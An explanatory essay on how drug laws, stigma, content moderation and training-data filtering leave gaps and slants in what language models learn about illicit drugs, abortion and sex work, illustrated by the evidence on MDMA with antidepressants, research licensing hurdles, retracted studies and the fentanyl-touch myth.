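# How legal prohibition and stigma distort what language models know about drugs, abortion and sex work

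## Restricted subjects and how a language model learns about them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text after learning patterns from a very large amount of existing text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them all sorts of questions, including some they would rather not ask a doctor. Some of these questions are about restricted subjects, which are subjects whose central activity is illegal in some places or heavily stigmatized. The main examples are illegal drugs, abortion and sex work. Law and stigma affect what researchers can study on these subjects and what people are willing to publish. Since a model learns from what people have published, gaps and distortions in the record could end up in its answers. Testing whether they do is difficult because a bad answer can have several causes.

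Stigma is social disapproval of a person or practice, and it discourages open discussion. *Drug-related stigma among people who inject drugs* develops a questionnaire to measure stigma and distinguishes enacted stigma (bad treatment a person has already had), anticipated stigma (bad treatment the person expects) and internalised stigma (shame). One statement tested for the questionnaire was "When I go for medical care, I try to hide my drug use."

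Harm reduction is a public-health approach that tries to lower the damage a practice does without requiring people to stop it. In *Harm Reduction Issues*, the US-based National Harm Reduction Coalition starts from the premise that drug use carries risk and that people can make it safer, for instance by lowering their chances of HIV, hepatitis C or overdose. In its principles, which Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction and Risk Management* reproduces, the Coalition expressly refuses to play down the dangers of illicit drugs.

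Some machine-learning papers use "harm reduction" in a different sense. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) uses it to mean removing toxic or otherwise harmful text from a model's training data. The two senses can conflict, since a filter that reduces harm in this second sense might well delete a page of safer-use advice.

### From a question to a reply

Someone might ask a chatbot whether it is dangerous to take MDMA (ecstasy) while on an antidepressant. People have sent similar questions to AddictionLink, a Finnish advice website. *Questions on Medicines, Alcohol, and Illicit Drug Interactions* (Vaarankorpi, Valkonen and Karttunen, 2026) examined 242 anonymous questions about mixing substances that the site received between 2011 and 2023. Sixty-five involved illicit substances. Antidepressants were the medicines mentioned most often in those 65, and nearly half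 of the questions that paired an antidepressant with an illicit substance mentioned a stimulant, a category that includes MDMA in the study.

The main worry about taking MDMA with antidepressants is serotonin syndrome, a life-threatening reaction to too much serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers. MDMA releases serotonin, and most antidepressants act on it too. Clinical trials of MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder recorded no serotonin syndrome, but *MDMA for the Treatment of Negative Symptoms in Schizophrenia*, a 2022 review, notes that participants stopped taking their serotonin-acting medicines before they took the drug. The trials are therefore nearly useless for judging the risk to someone still taking those medicines.

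Most of the remaining evidence comes from records of harm. Makunts, Jerome and colleagues (2022), in *Reported Cases of Serotonin Syndrome in MDMA Users in FAERS Database*, searched the US Food and Drug Administration's collection of adverse-event reports and found 20 cases of serotonin syndrome involving MDMA in about 17 years. All of them also listed another drug that acts on serotonin. That is a small number compared with the nearly twenty million people thought to use ecstasy, but the database includes only cases that someone reported.

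*The impact of antidepressant use on MDMA fatalities* (Rock, Rees and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,328 UK deaths in which toxicologists had detected MDMA with other drug-related deaths, matching each MDMA death to four others by age and sex. Antidepressants were present in 14% of the MDMA deaths and 25% of the others. After adjustment for other drugs and for whether the death was intentional, the odds of finding an antidepressant were about 40% lower in the MDMA deaths (odds ratio 0.595, 95% confidence interval 0.491 to 0.722). The difference was no longer statistically significant when the comparison was based on whether the person had a prescription for an antidepressant.

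Rock and colleagues take this as further evidence that antidepressants may protect against MDMA's toxicity. But everyone in the dataset had died, so it can't be used to estimate the risk to a living person who mixes the two, and the researchers accept that their study design cannot establish cause. Some people also skip their antidepressant when they plan to take MDMA, which could produce the same pattern even if antidepressants gave no protection. The paper does not report a result for monoamine oxidase inhibitors, an older class of antidepressant, because it covers only medicines with more than 30 detections or prescriptions. Pharmacologists warn more strongly against combining MDMA with this class than with any other.

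A good reply therefore has to depend on the antidepressant. Some combinations can kill, and the evidence on the common ones is mixed. Some people also take extra MDMA to make up for a dulled effect, which brings other dangers. A chatbot can give that reply only if the evidence passes intact through several stages between the researcher and the user.

Information about drug interactions has to exist and reach the public before a language model can learn it. Vaarankorpi and colleagues complain that studies of these interactions often cover a narrow set of combinations or rest on a few case reports, and that what the public can read for free varies considerably. Much practical advice is in online forums instead. Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *HRIPBench*, a test of how well models answer questions from people who use drugs, note that these forums depend on volunteers with gaps in their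 expertise.

A developer then assembles a training corpus, the text from which the model first learns. Before training begins, the developer uses data filters, which are rules or classifiers, to remove pages from the corpus. These filters might mistake a page about combining ecstasy with other drugs for something harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers do not release the code for their filters, so outsiders can seldom check for such mistakes.

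A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, comparing the prediction with what actually comes next, and adjusting its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make the actual continuation a little more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times, and no step checks whether a sentence is true. The trained model tends to continue sentences about MDMA and antidepressants roughly as its corpus did, but it has no copy of the UK study to consult. If a hundred pages carry a flat warning and one carries the odds ratios, the model will probably repeat the warning.

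In safety training, which comes afterwards, the developer teaches the model when to answer, when to add a warning and when to decline. A reply in which the model declines is called a refusal, and our questioner may get one even if the corpus contained a decent answer.

Some chatbots also use retrieval, in which software gives the model passages from chosen sources to use when it answers. Wang and colleagues built a retrieval system for drug questions. They cut trusted harm-reduction material into short overlapping passages and searched these by meaning for each question. They also ran a search by exact words, because drug names and doses need precise matching. Each passage's score was the sum, over the two searches, of 1/(k + rank), where rank is its position in the results and k is a constant that stops a single first place from dominating. The model received the selected passages along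 with the question.

Drugbot, a chatbot from the British drug-treatment charity Cranstoun, works similarly. According to TalkingDrugs' *Is There a Place for AI in Harm Reduction?*, it draws on a short list of sources that includes Crew 2000, DrugScience, PsychonautWiki and Wikipedia. Retrieval can supply facts missing from the model's training data, but it can't fill gaps where nobody has done the research.

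### Missing, slanted or unsaid

If the reply to the MDMA question is bad, it matters which of three things went wrong, because they call for different repairs.

The model may lack the fact. Perhaps its corpus contained almost nothing about monoamine oxidase inhibitors and MDMA, so it relies on general patterns in text about antidepressants. More training text or retrieval would help.

Alternatively, the model may have learned a slanted version. It could learn that every such combination is deadly if its corpus is full of official warnings, or, worse, that antidepressants protect people if the corpus has many copies of one encouraging abstract. Adding more text of the same sort won't correct the slant and may entrench it.

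A model may also have stored a fact but fail to state it. Safety training can cause this by producing a refusal or a vague warning instead of the answer. Models also often fail to recall facts they have learned. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed in the same context. They then asked four ordinary questions about the fact, in different wordings and in both directions (what did this band do, which band did this), and counted the fact as known only if the model answered each of them correctly more than half the time.

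GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without "thinking", the intermediate reasoning that some models generate before a final answer. Across the models in the study, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but could not be recalled directly. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports similar evidence from a different method. In three models, a scoring method based on internal activity revealed on average 40% more factual knowledge than methods based on outward behaviour.

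The figure of 95% to 98% cannot safely be applied to drug combinations. Calderon and colleagues did not test restricted subjects, and the Wikipedia facts they did test are about the easiest case, because developers favour Wikipedia as training material. They found that in the strongest models, storage was only a few percentage points worse for obscure facts than for popular ones, while the gap in recall often exceeded 25%. If restricted subjects are thinly covered in training data, some of a model's apparent ignorance of them may be poor recall.

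The faults also differ in how easily a tester can spot them. A refusal is visible, so Wang and colleagues count how often a model responds separately from how often it is right. A tester has to ask repeatedly, in different words and with varying amounts of context, to tell a missing fact from one the model failed to recall. Slant is the hardest to spot because testers mark a model against an answer key, and if the key comes from the same one-sided literature as the corpus, a slanted answer will earn full marks.

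Any of these faults can come with misplaced confidence. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence, about ninety are correct. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted the wrong answers of three models by whether the model could produce the right answer on other occasions and by how certain it was of the wrong one. They found confident errors both when the model lacked the fact and when it consistently gave the correct answer if asked plainly. These were small models and trivia questions, so the exact rates mean little for a current chatbot, but the result weakens the assumption that a model which has the right answer will at least show uncertainty when it gives a wrong one.

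Users also cannot judge a reply's accuracy by its tone. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* discusses the case of Sam Nelson, a Californian teenager who died of an overdose after taking drug advice from ChatGPT. In the article, Dr. Curtis explains that replies can sound credible, compassionate and clinically informed and still contain critical errors.

### Who asks, and why they ask a chatbot

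The best current figures on chatbot use for drug information come from *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (Triguero Roura and Mauro, 2026), an April 2026 survey of 995 US adults aged 18 to 29. Of these, 32.3% had ever used a chatbot or similar tool for information about substances, compared with 57.5% who had used Google. Among the 321 people in the chatbot group, 93% had asked about the consequences of use, such as its risks, 49% about the substances themselves, including dosage, and 35% about addiction and related topics. Nearly half of this group looked for substance information this way at least once a month.

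These people rated chatbots as slightly less helpful on substances than in general (4.12 against 4.44 on a five-point scale) but slightly more trustworthy (3.66 against 3.51). The respondents were paid online volunteers, who may use AI more than their peers, so the one-in-three figure could be too high. The published results do not separate illegal drugs from other substances, and the survey did not examine the chatbots' replies.

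KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In an earlier poll of 1,343 adults, published in March, KFF (2026) asked people why they used AI for health. Among those who had done so in the past year, 65% called speed a major reason, making it the most common, and 36% said the same of feeling more comfortable looking things up privately. Among users under 30, 38% cited having no regular doctor or being unable to get an appointment. KFF asked about health in general, so its polls don't show how many people use AI to ask about abortion or illegal drugs.

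Privacy is likely to matter more on restricted subjects. Someone who asks a doctor about ecstasy has to admit to using it, and may expect a lecture or a note in the file. People worry about confidentiality even at services designed for people who use drugs. *Understanding Drug and Alcohol Staff Perspectives*, a 2025 study of drug checking (testing a drug sample to find out what is in it), found that 20 of 23 staff members saw confidentiality as a significant barrier for clients, mainly because clients feared the police. Some clients also feared that family or colleagues would see them at the door. The makers of Toxibot, an Argentinian harm-reduction chatbot on WhatsApp, told TalkingDrugs that openly giving such advice at a party there can lead to arrests or to the organisers losing their licence, risks that a message on a phone avoids.

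Embarrassment can also make people prefer talking to a computer. *Using a Digital Parenting Intervention to Prevent Intimate Partner Violence* describes a South African father in a chatbot-based parenting programme who preferred it "because it won't judge you". He was discussing family life, but his reason applies at least as well to drugs.

However, users seem to know that a tool that doesn't judge them could still expose them. Participants in *Usability and Acceptability of a Pregnancy App for Substance Use Screening* (2025) thought that telling an app about drug use might feel less stigmatising than telling a person. But they said their comfort would depend on whether the drug was legal, and they worried that health workers or social services might get access to what they had entered. In KFF's March poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI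 tools. If that concern leads someone asking about MDMA not to name their antidepressant, the AI tool lacks the detail on which the right answer most depends.

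## How law and stigma shape what is studied and published

A researcher who wanted to fill the gap in the evidence on MDMA and antidepressants would first need permission to possess MDMA. In the United States the drug is in Schedule I, the strictest of five lists under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana* (2026), drugs in Schedule I have no accepted medical use under federal law, and it is a crime to make, supply or possess them outside federally approved studies. Drugs on the other four lists have accepted medical uses. The lists are a poor guide to how dangerous a drug is. Heroin, LSD and most cannabis are in Schedule I, while cocaine and methamphetamine are in the less strict Schedule II because each has a minor medical use.

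### Permission, supply and money

For decades the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices drugs, had to approve each Schedule I study separately. According to Ropes & Gray's *HALT Fentanyl Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rules, a researcher had to apply for a DEA registration for each research site, submit the study protocol and wait, even if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already reviewing the same protocol. Marijuana Moment, a cannabis policy news site, reports that the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), the main US funder of drug research, told Congress that researchers had reported waiting more than a year for a new registration. *Reforming Outdated Barriers to Research on Mental Health and Addiction Treatment* (McQuillan and Glastra, 2025) quotes NIDA's director, Nora Volkow, as saying in 2021, "I always hesitate to go into doing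 research with Schedule I drugs."

The HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law in July 2025, should shorten the wait. If a study has an active FDA application or funding from certain federal departments, a researcher who already holds a Schedule I or II registration can notify the DEA and start 30 days later. The DEA has 45 days to register a researcher who isn't yet registered or begin proceedings to refuse. But the agency missed its 16 January 2026 deadline for issuing rules, according to the Office of Congressman Cohen's *Congressman Cohen Seeks Clarity*. In July 2026 the campaign group Students for Sensible Drug Policy complained in *One Year After the HALT Fentanyl Act, Scientists Are Still Waiting* that key research provisions were still not in effect.

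A registered researcher also has to obtain the drug. The DEA sets annual production quotas for Schedule I drugs, and from 1968 until 2021 a single farm at the University of Mississippi grew all the cannabis that American researchers could legally use. NIDA warned Congress that scientists' inability to study the products sold in dispensaries was a public health concern. Customers may learn little about the concentrates they buy from even a sound trial of government-grown cannabis.

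British researchers have faced similar obstacles. In *Illegal Drugs Laws*, Nutt (2015) wrote that a Schedule 1 licence cost about £5,000, including security and police checks, and took about a year to obtain. Only four British hospitals held one, although every hospital could stock heroin, which is in Schedule 2 in Britain. His group's cannabis study stalled because the authorities treated the placebo as a Schedule 1 drug too. The import and export licences lasted eight weeks and tended to expire before the university and the supplier had finished the paperwork. When he wrote, the group was on its third licence for the placebo and still had not received any. He estimated that such restrictions raised the cost of a study about tenfold.

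In 2013, David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist at Imperial College London, and two chemists, Leslie King and David Nichols, argued more broadly that Schedule I status is circular. A drug goes on the list partly because it has no accepted medical use, and the controls then obstruct the trials that could establish one. They added that the "illegal" label deters funders and ethics committees, so most of the research that still took place looked for harm. Imperial College London's *Drug laws censor science* names two British scientific societies that endorsed their call for reform.

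Nutt is a campaigner as well as a scientist, and his tenfold figure comes from his own group's experience. Research has also grown considerably since he wrote. Ramaekers, Bade and Hall (2026), in *How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits*, cite current work on psilocybin, LSD and DMT for depression and anxiety, and a placebo-controlled trial in which methylone, a relative of MDMA, reduced symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder for at least 64 days. Research under Schedule I is possible but slow and expensive, which matters most for drugs that have no company or charity backing them.

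Ramaekers and colleagues report that authorities have detected more than 1,400 novel psychoactive substances since 2009. These are synthetic drugs designed to mimic illegal ones while staying outside drug-control treaties. Among the newer synthetic psychedelics they discuss, researchers have given only 2C-B to people under controlled conditions. For nearly all the other novel substances, there is no trial that a person or a language model could use to answer questions about safe doses.

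Ramaekers and colleagues also describe scheduling as a ratchet. Officials can restrict a drug on early signs of harm, but they want stronger evidence before they relax the restriction, and the restriction makes that evidence harder to gather. In 2020 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs took cannabis out of the most restrictive category of the 1961 drug treaty after 59 years, by 27 votes to 25 with one abstention. Proposed restrictions don't always take effect, though. In 2016 the DEA dropped a plan to put the main active chemicals of kratom, a Southeast Asian plant, in Schedule I after scientists and the public objected, and federal funding for human studies followed.

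Ten years later, in August 2026, DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) put three of kratom's chemical relatives in Schedule I until August 2028 to avoid what the agency considered an imminent hazard to public safety. The order applies Schedule I controls to researchers as well as sellers. That month the agency also continued with an emergency listing of SR-17018, an opioid compound that came out of publicly funded research on safer pain treatment. SSDP's *DEA Ignores Legal Challenge, Moves Forward With Emergency Schedule I Placement* (2026) warns that this could obstruct further study. The HALT Act lets scientists continue a study when its drug enters Schedule I, but only if they already have a Schedule I registration and apply to add the new drug.

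Funding has leaned towards harm as well. In 2020 *Science* reported an analysis by the consultant Jim Hudson of about $1.56 billion in cannabis research grants from the United States, Canada and Britain between 2000 and 2018. About half the money went to studying possible harms, far more than went to studying medical uses. Over $1 billion of the total came from the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA). Studying abuse is the institute's purpose, and its findings are no less true for that. But the resulting literature covers addiction and brain changes in detail and has much less on the questions people who use drugs tend to ask, such as how long to wait between doses.

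### Where cannabis stands

The legal status of cannabis is changing more than that of any other Schedule I drug. On 23 April 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced an order that immediately moved FDA-approved products containing marijuana, and marijuana under a state medical licence, to Schedule III. Other marijuana stays in Schedule I. The Congressional Research Service notes that researchers can now obtain cannabis from a state-licensed source without liability under the Controlled Substances Act. This partly addresses NIDA's complaint about dispensary products.

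A second proposal would move all marijuana to Schedule III. Federal health officials recommended this in 2023, and the Justice Department proposed a rule in May 2024. The DEA held hearings in the summer of 2026. In August, the government asked the judge, Derek Julius, to recommend the change "expeditiously" (Hasse 2026, *Marijuana Rescheduling*). Opponents then tried to reopen the hearing because a federal watchdog had found gaps in how agencies schedule drugs. The judge refused, but he admitted the watchdog's report and allowed further briefs (NORML 2026, *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing*). The parties had filed the last of these by 6 November, and the judge had not yet issued his decision (Angell 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

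Full rescheduling might help research less than its supporters hope. The Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act of 2022 created a separate approval procedure for marijuana studies that still applies whatever schedule the drug is in. According to the Cannabis Regulators Association, quoted in CRB Monitor News (2026), the law's requirements are lighter than Schedule I's but heavier than Schedule III's, and it remains unclear which requirements the DEA will use.

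### Unknown doses and people who stay hidden

Licensing explains why trials are missing, but doctors also learn about drugs from ordinary use. They know roughly what a patient on a prescription medicine took, but when someone comes to hospital after taking ecstasy, the doctor may record only what the patient thought the pill was. Unless a laboratory tests a sample, a case report about "ecstasy" may describe some other drug, or MDMA at an unknown dose.

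Drug-checking services fill part of this gap. A systematic review that Drug Policy Facts reproduces mentions 31 such services in 20 countries in 2017. Their pooled results show what is in circulation, but only among people who chose to have a sample tested. Even when the dose is known, the amount that reaches the blood can vary widely between people, as Ramaekers and colleagues note of volunteers in controlled studies of JWH-018, an early synthetic cannabinoid. Outside the laboratory, the unknown dose adds to this uncertainty.

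Surveys have a different weakness because people conceal what they do. Researchers at the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, compared the abortions women reported in three large US surveys with counts from clinics (Lindberg and colleagues, 2020, *Abortion Reporting in the United States*). Women had reported only about 30% to 40% of the expected number. Abortion was legal throughout the country in the years these surveys covered, so stigma probably explains more of the shortfall than fear of prosecution does. Household surveys of drug use also miss people in prison and many who are homeless. Reuter, Caulkins and Midgette (2021) use their conclusion as the title of their paper, *Heroin use cannot be measured adequately with a general population survey*.

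Researchers can seek out hidden groups, but the people they find are rarely typical. Bosco, Otenen and Shih (2025), in *Exploring the Motivations and the Concerns Behind Self-Managed Medication Abortion*, interviewed 20 American women who had bought abortion pills online without a prescription. They advertised on three Reddit forums and wrote privately to people who had posted their stories there, but none of the people they wrote to replied. Three quarters of the women interviewed lived in states where abortion was legal, although bans were one of the main reasons for the study.

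Protecting such people also removes detail from what researchers publish. Bosco and colleagues chose not to ask about race, education or employment, deleted the recordings after transcription, and altered quotations so that nobody could trace them to a speaker. These precautions were sensible when prosecution was possible, but readers cannot tell whether poorer women had a different experience or read the participants' exact words.

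### Errors that entered the record

A mistake may stand for longer when few groups can repeat the experiment. In September 2002, George Ricaurte and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published a study in *Science* that seemed to show one night's use of ecstasy could cause severe brain damage. They gave monkeys and baboons two or three doses, three hours apart, to imitate a night of recreational use, and reported heavy damage to the cells that use dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. They suggested that users might be at risk of Parkinson's disease. Critics immediately pointed out that two of the ten animals had died, which was hard to reconcile with the millions of people who had taken similar doses and survived.

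The researchers then failed to reproduce their own result. They traced the problem to two bottles that had arrived from the same supplier, apparently with their labels swapped. All but one of the animals had received methamphetamine, which was already known to damage dopamine cells. The researchers retracted the paper in September 2003.

In one sense the system worked, since the researchers found their own error within a year. But the first result had made headlines around the world just as Congress was debating a bill aimed at raves, and the retraction could not undo that coverage. Schedule I rules did not cause the label swap, but they probably limited how many other laboratories could quickly check such a striking claim.

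The abortion case is more bitterly disputed. In February 2024 the publisher Sage retracted three papers from its journal *Health Services Research and Managerial Epidemiology*. James Studnicki of the Charlotte Lozier Institute, the research arm of an anti-abortion organisation, had led all three. The best known, from 2021, used records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and reported that emergency-room visits were more common after abortions with pills than after surgical ones. A federal judge in Texas cited two of the papers in 2023 when he tried to suspend approval of the abortion drug mifepristone.

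Sage's first reason was conflicts of interest. Nearly all the researchers had undeclared ties to anti-abortion organisations, and one peer reviewer had worked for the same institute as the lead author. Its second reason was the quality of the research. Independent experts whom Sage then consulted found unjustified assumptions, errors of analysis and misleading presentation. One common criticism of the 2021 paper is that an emergency room visit does not always mean a complication, because some patients go to ask whether their bleeding is normal. The researchers reject all of this, point out that their affiliations appeared in the papers, and have taken legal action against Sage. Undeclared interests alone would not show that the numbers were wrong, so the case against the papers rests mainly on the criticism of their methods.

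Journals cannot retract a statistic that spreads by repetition. Campaigners and politicians have often claimed that between 100,000 and 300,000 American children are trafficked for sex each year. In 2015 Glenn Kessler, then the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker, traced the claim to a 2001 report by Richard Estes and Neil Weiner of the University of Pennsylvania. The report used data from the 1990s to estimate how many young people were *at risk* of commercial sexual exploitation. Its risk groups included runaways and also teenagers who lived near the Mexican or Canadian border and had access to a car. The groups overlapped, so the same child could count more than once.

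As people repeated the figure, they changed "at risk" to "trafficked" and treated a total as a yearly number. In 2008, the Crimes Against Children Research Center at the University of New Hampshire reviewed the available estimates and advised people not to cite any of them, because none had a sound scientific basis. The true number remains unknown. More pages will repeat the large figure than explain where it came from, because it is much quicker to repeat than to explain.

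### What platforms and governments take down

Good information can disappear even after it is published. In April 2018 the United States enacted FOSTA-SESTA, which made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also narrowed Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The law was meant to fight trafficking, but "facilitate" is a broad word, and site owners acted before courts had interpreted it. Craigslist closed its personal ads two days after the Senate vote, saying it could not take the risk. Reddit shut several forums about escorting the same week. The Erotic Review, where clients rated sex workers, blocked American visitors.

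Federal agents seized Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, on 6 April 2018, five days before the president signed the bill. Prosecutors used older laws, although the site's closure is often attributed to the new one. The seizure and the signing came so close together that their effects are difficult to separate. In *Erased*, Blunt and Wolf (2020) surveyed sex workers, who described losing income and ways of screening clients after the closures. A sex-worker-led group that opposed the law ran the survey and recruited respondents through its own networks, so the percentages may not hold for sex workers in general.

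Nobody had catalogued the safety advice that disappeared along with the advertisements, so it is hard to say how much was lost. Prosecutors have rarely used the new crime. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, found in 2021 that they had brought one case under it. It also found that the market had scattered to sites abroad, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence. In 2023, five years after the sites disappeared, a federal appeals court read the law narrowly, as covering people who aid or abet prostitution but not those who only discuss it or give health advice.

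Platforms' own rules have a similar effect on drug information. Gomes and Sultan (2024), in *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms and its impact on digital harm reduction*, argue that rules against promoting drugs also catch posts meant to keep people who use drugs alive. An alert about a dangerous batch of pills, like an advertisement for it, has to name the drug and describe the pill. Organisations that fear losing an account may use coded spellings or leave out details, and what stays online is then vaguer than what they know.

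A small test by the Associated Press in June 2022 suggested that Facebook moderated abortion posts unevenly. A reporter posted an offer to mail abortion pills to anyone who sent an address, and Facebook removed it within a minute. The same offer with "a gun" or "weed" in place of the pills stayed up. Meta, which owns Facebook, replied that its rules forbid giving away or selling medicines but allow people to discuss access to them, and conceded that it had enforced the rules wrongly in some cases. One reporter's posts cannot show how often this happens. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, collected nearly a hundred examples of removed or restricted abortion posts and judged that most of them broke none of the platforms' published rules. Aggrieved people sent in these examples, so they show that errors occur but not how common they are.

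Governments remove their own pages too. The US health department's site on reproductive rights, which explained abortion and contraception coverage, went offline on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. Eleven days later, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took down many pages to comply with an order on "gender ideology". These included pages on HIV and the agency's guidance for doctors on which contraceptives are safe for which patients. In February, after a doctors' group sued, a federal judge ordered the health agencies to restore many of the pages.

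Taking a page down for two weeks may have little effect on a language model, because developers draw on web archives that hold older copies. Permanent removal does more harm, because nobody updates the archived copy and it slowly becomes inaccurate. Developers' own data filters also remove pages, often using cruder criteria than any government does.

### Text written to persuade

Campaigners have a strong motive to publish when others stay silent, and they write a large share of the online material about abortion and sex work. The Guttmacher and Charlotte Lozier institutes both publish research in the same sober format, and a reader who doesn't know their positions could take either for a neutral body. Bosco and colleagues cite work showing that anti-abortion organisations have posed as legitimate health sources to delay or prevent abortions. They also cite a study of YouTube videos about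 abortion procedures, in which anti-abortion videos contained the most misinformation and videos supporting abortion rights the least. Bosco and colleagues describe themselves as strongly pro-choice. Their position is no reason to dismiss the finding, but a careful reader would want to know what the YouTube researchers counted as misinformation.

Claims about "abortion pill reversal" have spread online well beyond what the evidence supports. Many anti-abortion sites claim that taking the hormone progesterone after mifepristone can stop an abortion that has begun. The support for this comes mainly from case series without a proper comparison group. Mitchell Creinin and colleagues planned a randomised trial of 40 women but stopped after enrolling 12, because three had bled severely enough to need an ambulance. Two of those three had received a placebo. The trial was too small to show whether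 progesterone works, and the bleeding mainly suggests that it is risky to take mifepristone and then skip the second abortion drug. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists considers reversal unproven.

Writers on sex work show which side they are on by the words they use. Amnesty International, which has called for decriminalisation since 2016, writes of "sex workers", while the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women, which wants to punish buyers, writes of "prostituted women". Supporters of decriminalisation cite New Zealand, which decriminalised the trade in 2003, and supporters of punishing buyers cite Sweden, which banned buying sex in 1999. Both sides can point to real studies, but the studies may draw on different groups of women. A health clinic for working women will meet different people from a programme that helps women leave, so research that recruits through one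 will have a different sample from research that recruits through the other. A model that learns from both sides' writing may well give a different account of the same facts depending on which term the user types.

### Can touching fentanyl kill?

Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid many times stronger than heroin, has killed hundreds of thousands of Americans who swallowed, smoked, snorted or injected it. The claim that someone can overdose just by touching the powder or standing near it spread after 2016, when the DEA released a video warning police officers that a tiny amount on the skin could be deadly. Local news then regularly ran stories about officers who collapsed after a search.

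In *Fentanyl panic goes viral*, Beletsky and colleagues (2020) measured how widely the claim spread by collecting 551 American news articles on the subject from 2015 to 2019 and counting their Facebook shares. Articles that repeated the claim received about 450,000 shares, and articles that corrected it received fewer than 30,000, a ratio of about 15 to one. The researchers estimated potential audiences of nearly 70 million and 4.6 million respectively, but these totals are generous because they include everyone who might have seen a post. The ratio is more useful, although it also measures sharing rather than the number of pages a model could learn from.

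Toxicologists think the claim is wrong. In 2017 the American College of Medical Toxicology and the American Academy of Clinical Toxicology estimated how long a person would take to absorb 100 micrograms of fentanyl, roughly a medical dose, through the skin or by breathing it. They based the skin estimate on medical fentanyl patches, which are designed to deliver the drug that way. A person with patches covering both palms would need about 14 minutes. Dry powder crosses the skin far less easily, covers less of it, and washes off. They based the air estimate on the highest airborne concentration recorded in fentanyl factories, which an unprotected worker would have to breathe for 200 minutes.

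The symptoms do not fit either. Opioids make people drowsy, narrow their pupils and slow their breathing until it stops. The officers in the news stories more often described dizziness, tingling and a racing heart, which look like panic. Their distress may have been real, since people who believe they have touched a lethal poison have good reason to panic. Few of the stories reported a toxicology test, which could have settled the question.

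The belief that touching the powder is dangerous can itself do harm, because a bystander who fears it may hesitate to help someone who has stopped breathing. The DEA's early warnings supported this belief. Federal agencies later issued joint advice that brief skin contact should cause no harm if the person promptly washes with water, but the earlier warnings and the news reports that quoted them are still online. Someone who prefers official sources, or a developer who favors them when choosing training text, would have picked up the error from those warnings.

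### Prohibition also produces text

Some restricted subjects are extensively documented. Fentanyl has a vast literature because it kills so many people, and addiction research has received billions of dollars. Abortion has been the subject of large clinical studies in many countries for decades, as well as constant political argument.

Illegality itself generates documents, including the filings from every prosecution and the record of the hearing on rescheduling marijuana. According to NORML, which campaigns to reform marijuana laws, the hearing record already contains over 2,500 pages of witness testimony and several thousand pages of documentary evidence, all about a drug that scientists struggle to study. The DEA limited the outside participants to opponents of rescheduling, and the government made the case for it. Criminal court files are skewed in another way, since they describe the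 people the police caught and the episodes that went wrong.

Stigma also pushes people to write, provided they can stay anonymous. Bosco and colleagues note that pseudonyms let people speak openly on drug forums, and the forums where they recruited are full of first-hand accounts of abortions that the women may never have mentioned to a doctor. For an obscure stimulant, first-hand accounts may be nearly all that has been written. They include details that no trial has recorded, such as how long the effects last and which combinations people regretted. But they also rely on users' guesses about what they took, and users who died could not report their experiences.

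Thin coverage therefore has to be shown separately for each subject, and often for each question. Much has been written about whether MDMA can damage the brain, but very little about how it interacts with one particular older antidepressant. Large studies have examined the safety of abortion pills taken under medical supervision, while evidence on the experience of women who buy them from an unlicensed website comes from work like those 20 interviews. Writing about sex work covers law and morality far more than practical advice on staying safe, some of which was on sites that closed in 2018.

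## How training-data filters remove text on drugs and sex

Most developers begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that contains a lot of spam and pornography, and run it through a series of filters. A page about taking MDMA with an antidepressant may have to pass a check of its web address, a search for banned words, a classifier that detects abusive language and another that rates writing quality, though few pipelines use all four.

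Most of the text that training-data filters remove has nothing to do with drugs or sex. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that discarded nearly 90% of Common Crawl's pages, mainly because they were not in English, were badly formed or repeated other pages. Filters aimed at sex and abuse remove far less text, but they are much more likely to remove text on restricted subjects.

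### Blocked addresses

The check that takes the least computation looks only at a page's address, not its text. Penedo and colleagues banned about 4.6 million sites from RefinedWeb, the corpus used to train the Falcon models of 2023. They took the list from Université Toulouse Capitole in France, where Fabrice Prigent maintains it to help universities and schools control what people view on their networks. About 99% of the entries they used were adult sites. Bots and volunteers both add to the list, and Prigent (2020) admits in the notes to an older version that "mistakes may exist".

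In a trial on 832 million pages, 0.73% matched the blocklist. The Falcon team then inspected every address with more than 4,000 matches and removed the harmless ones from the list, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. There were fewer than 100 of these, but they accounted for a significant share of the matches. A clinic or charity with a few hundred pages would have had too few to reach 4,000 matches, so if it had been listed by mistake, it would have stayed on the list.

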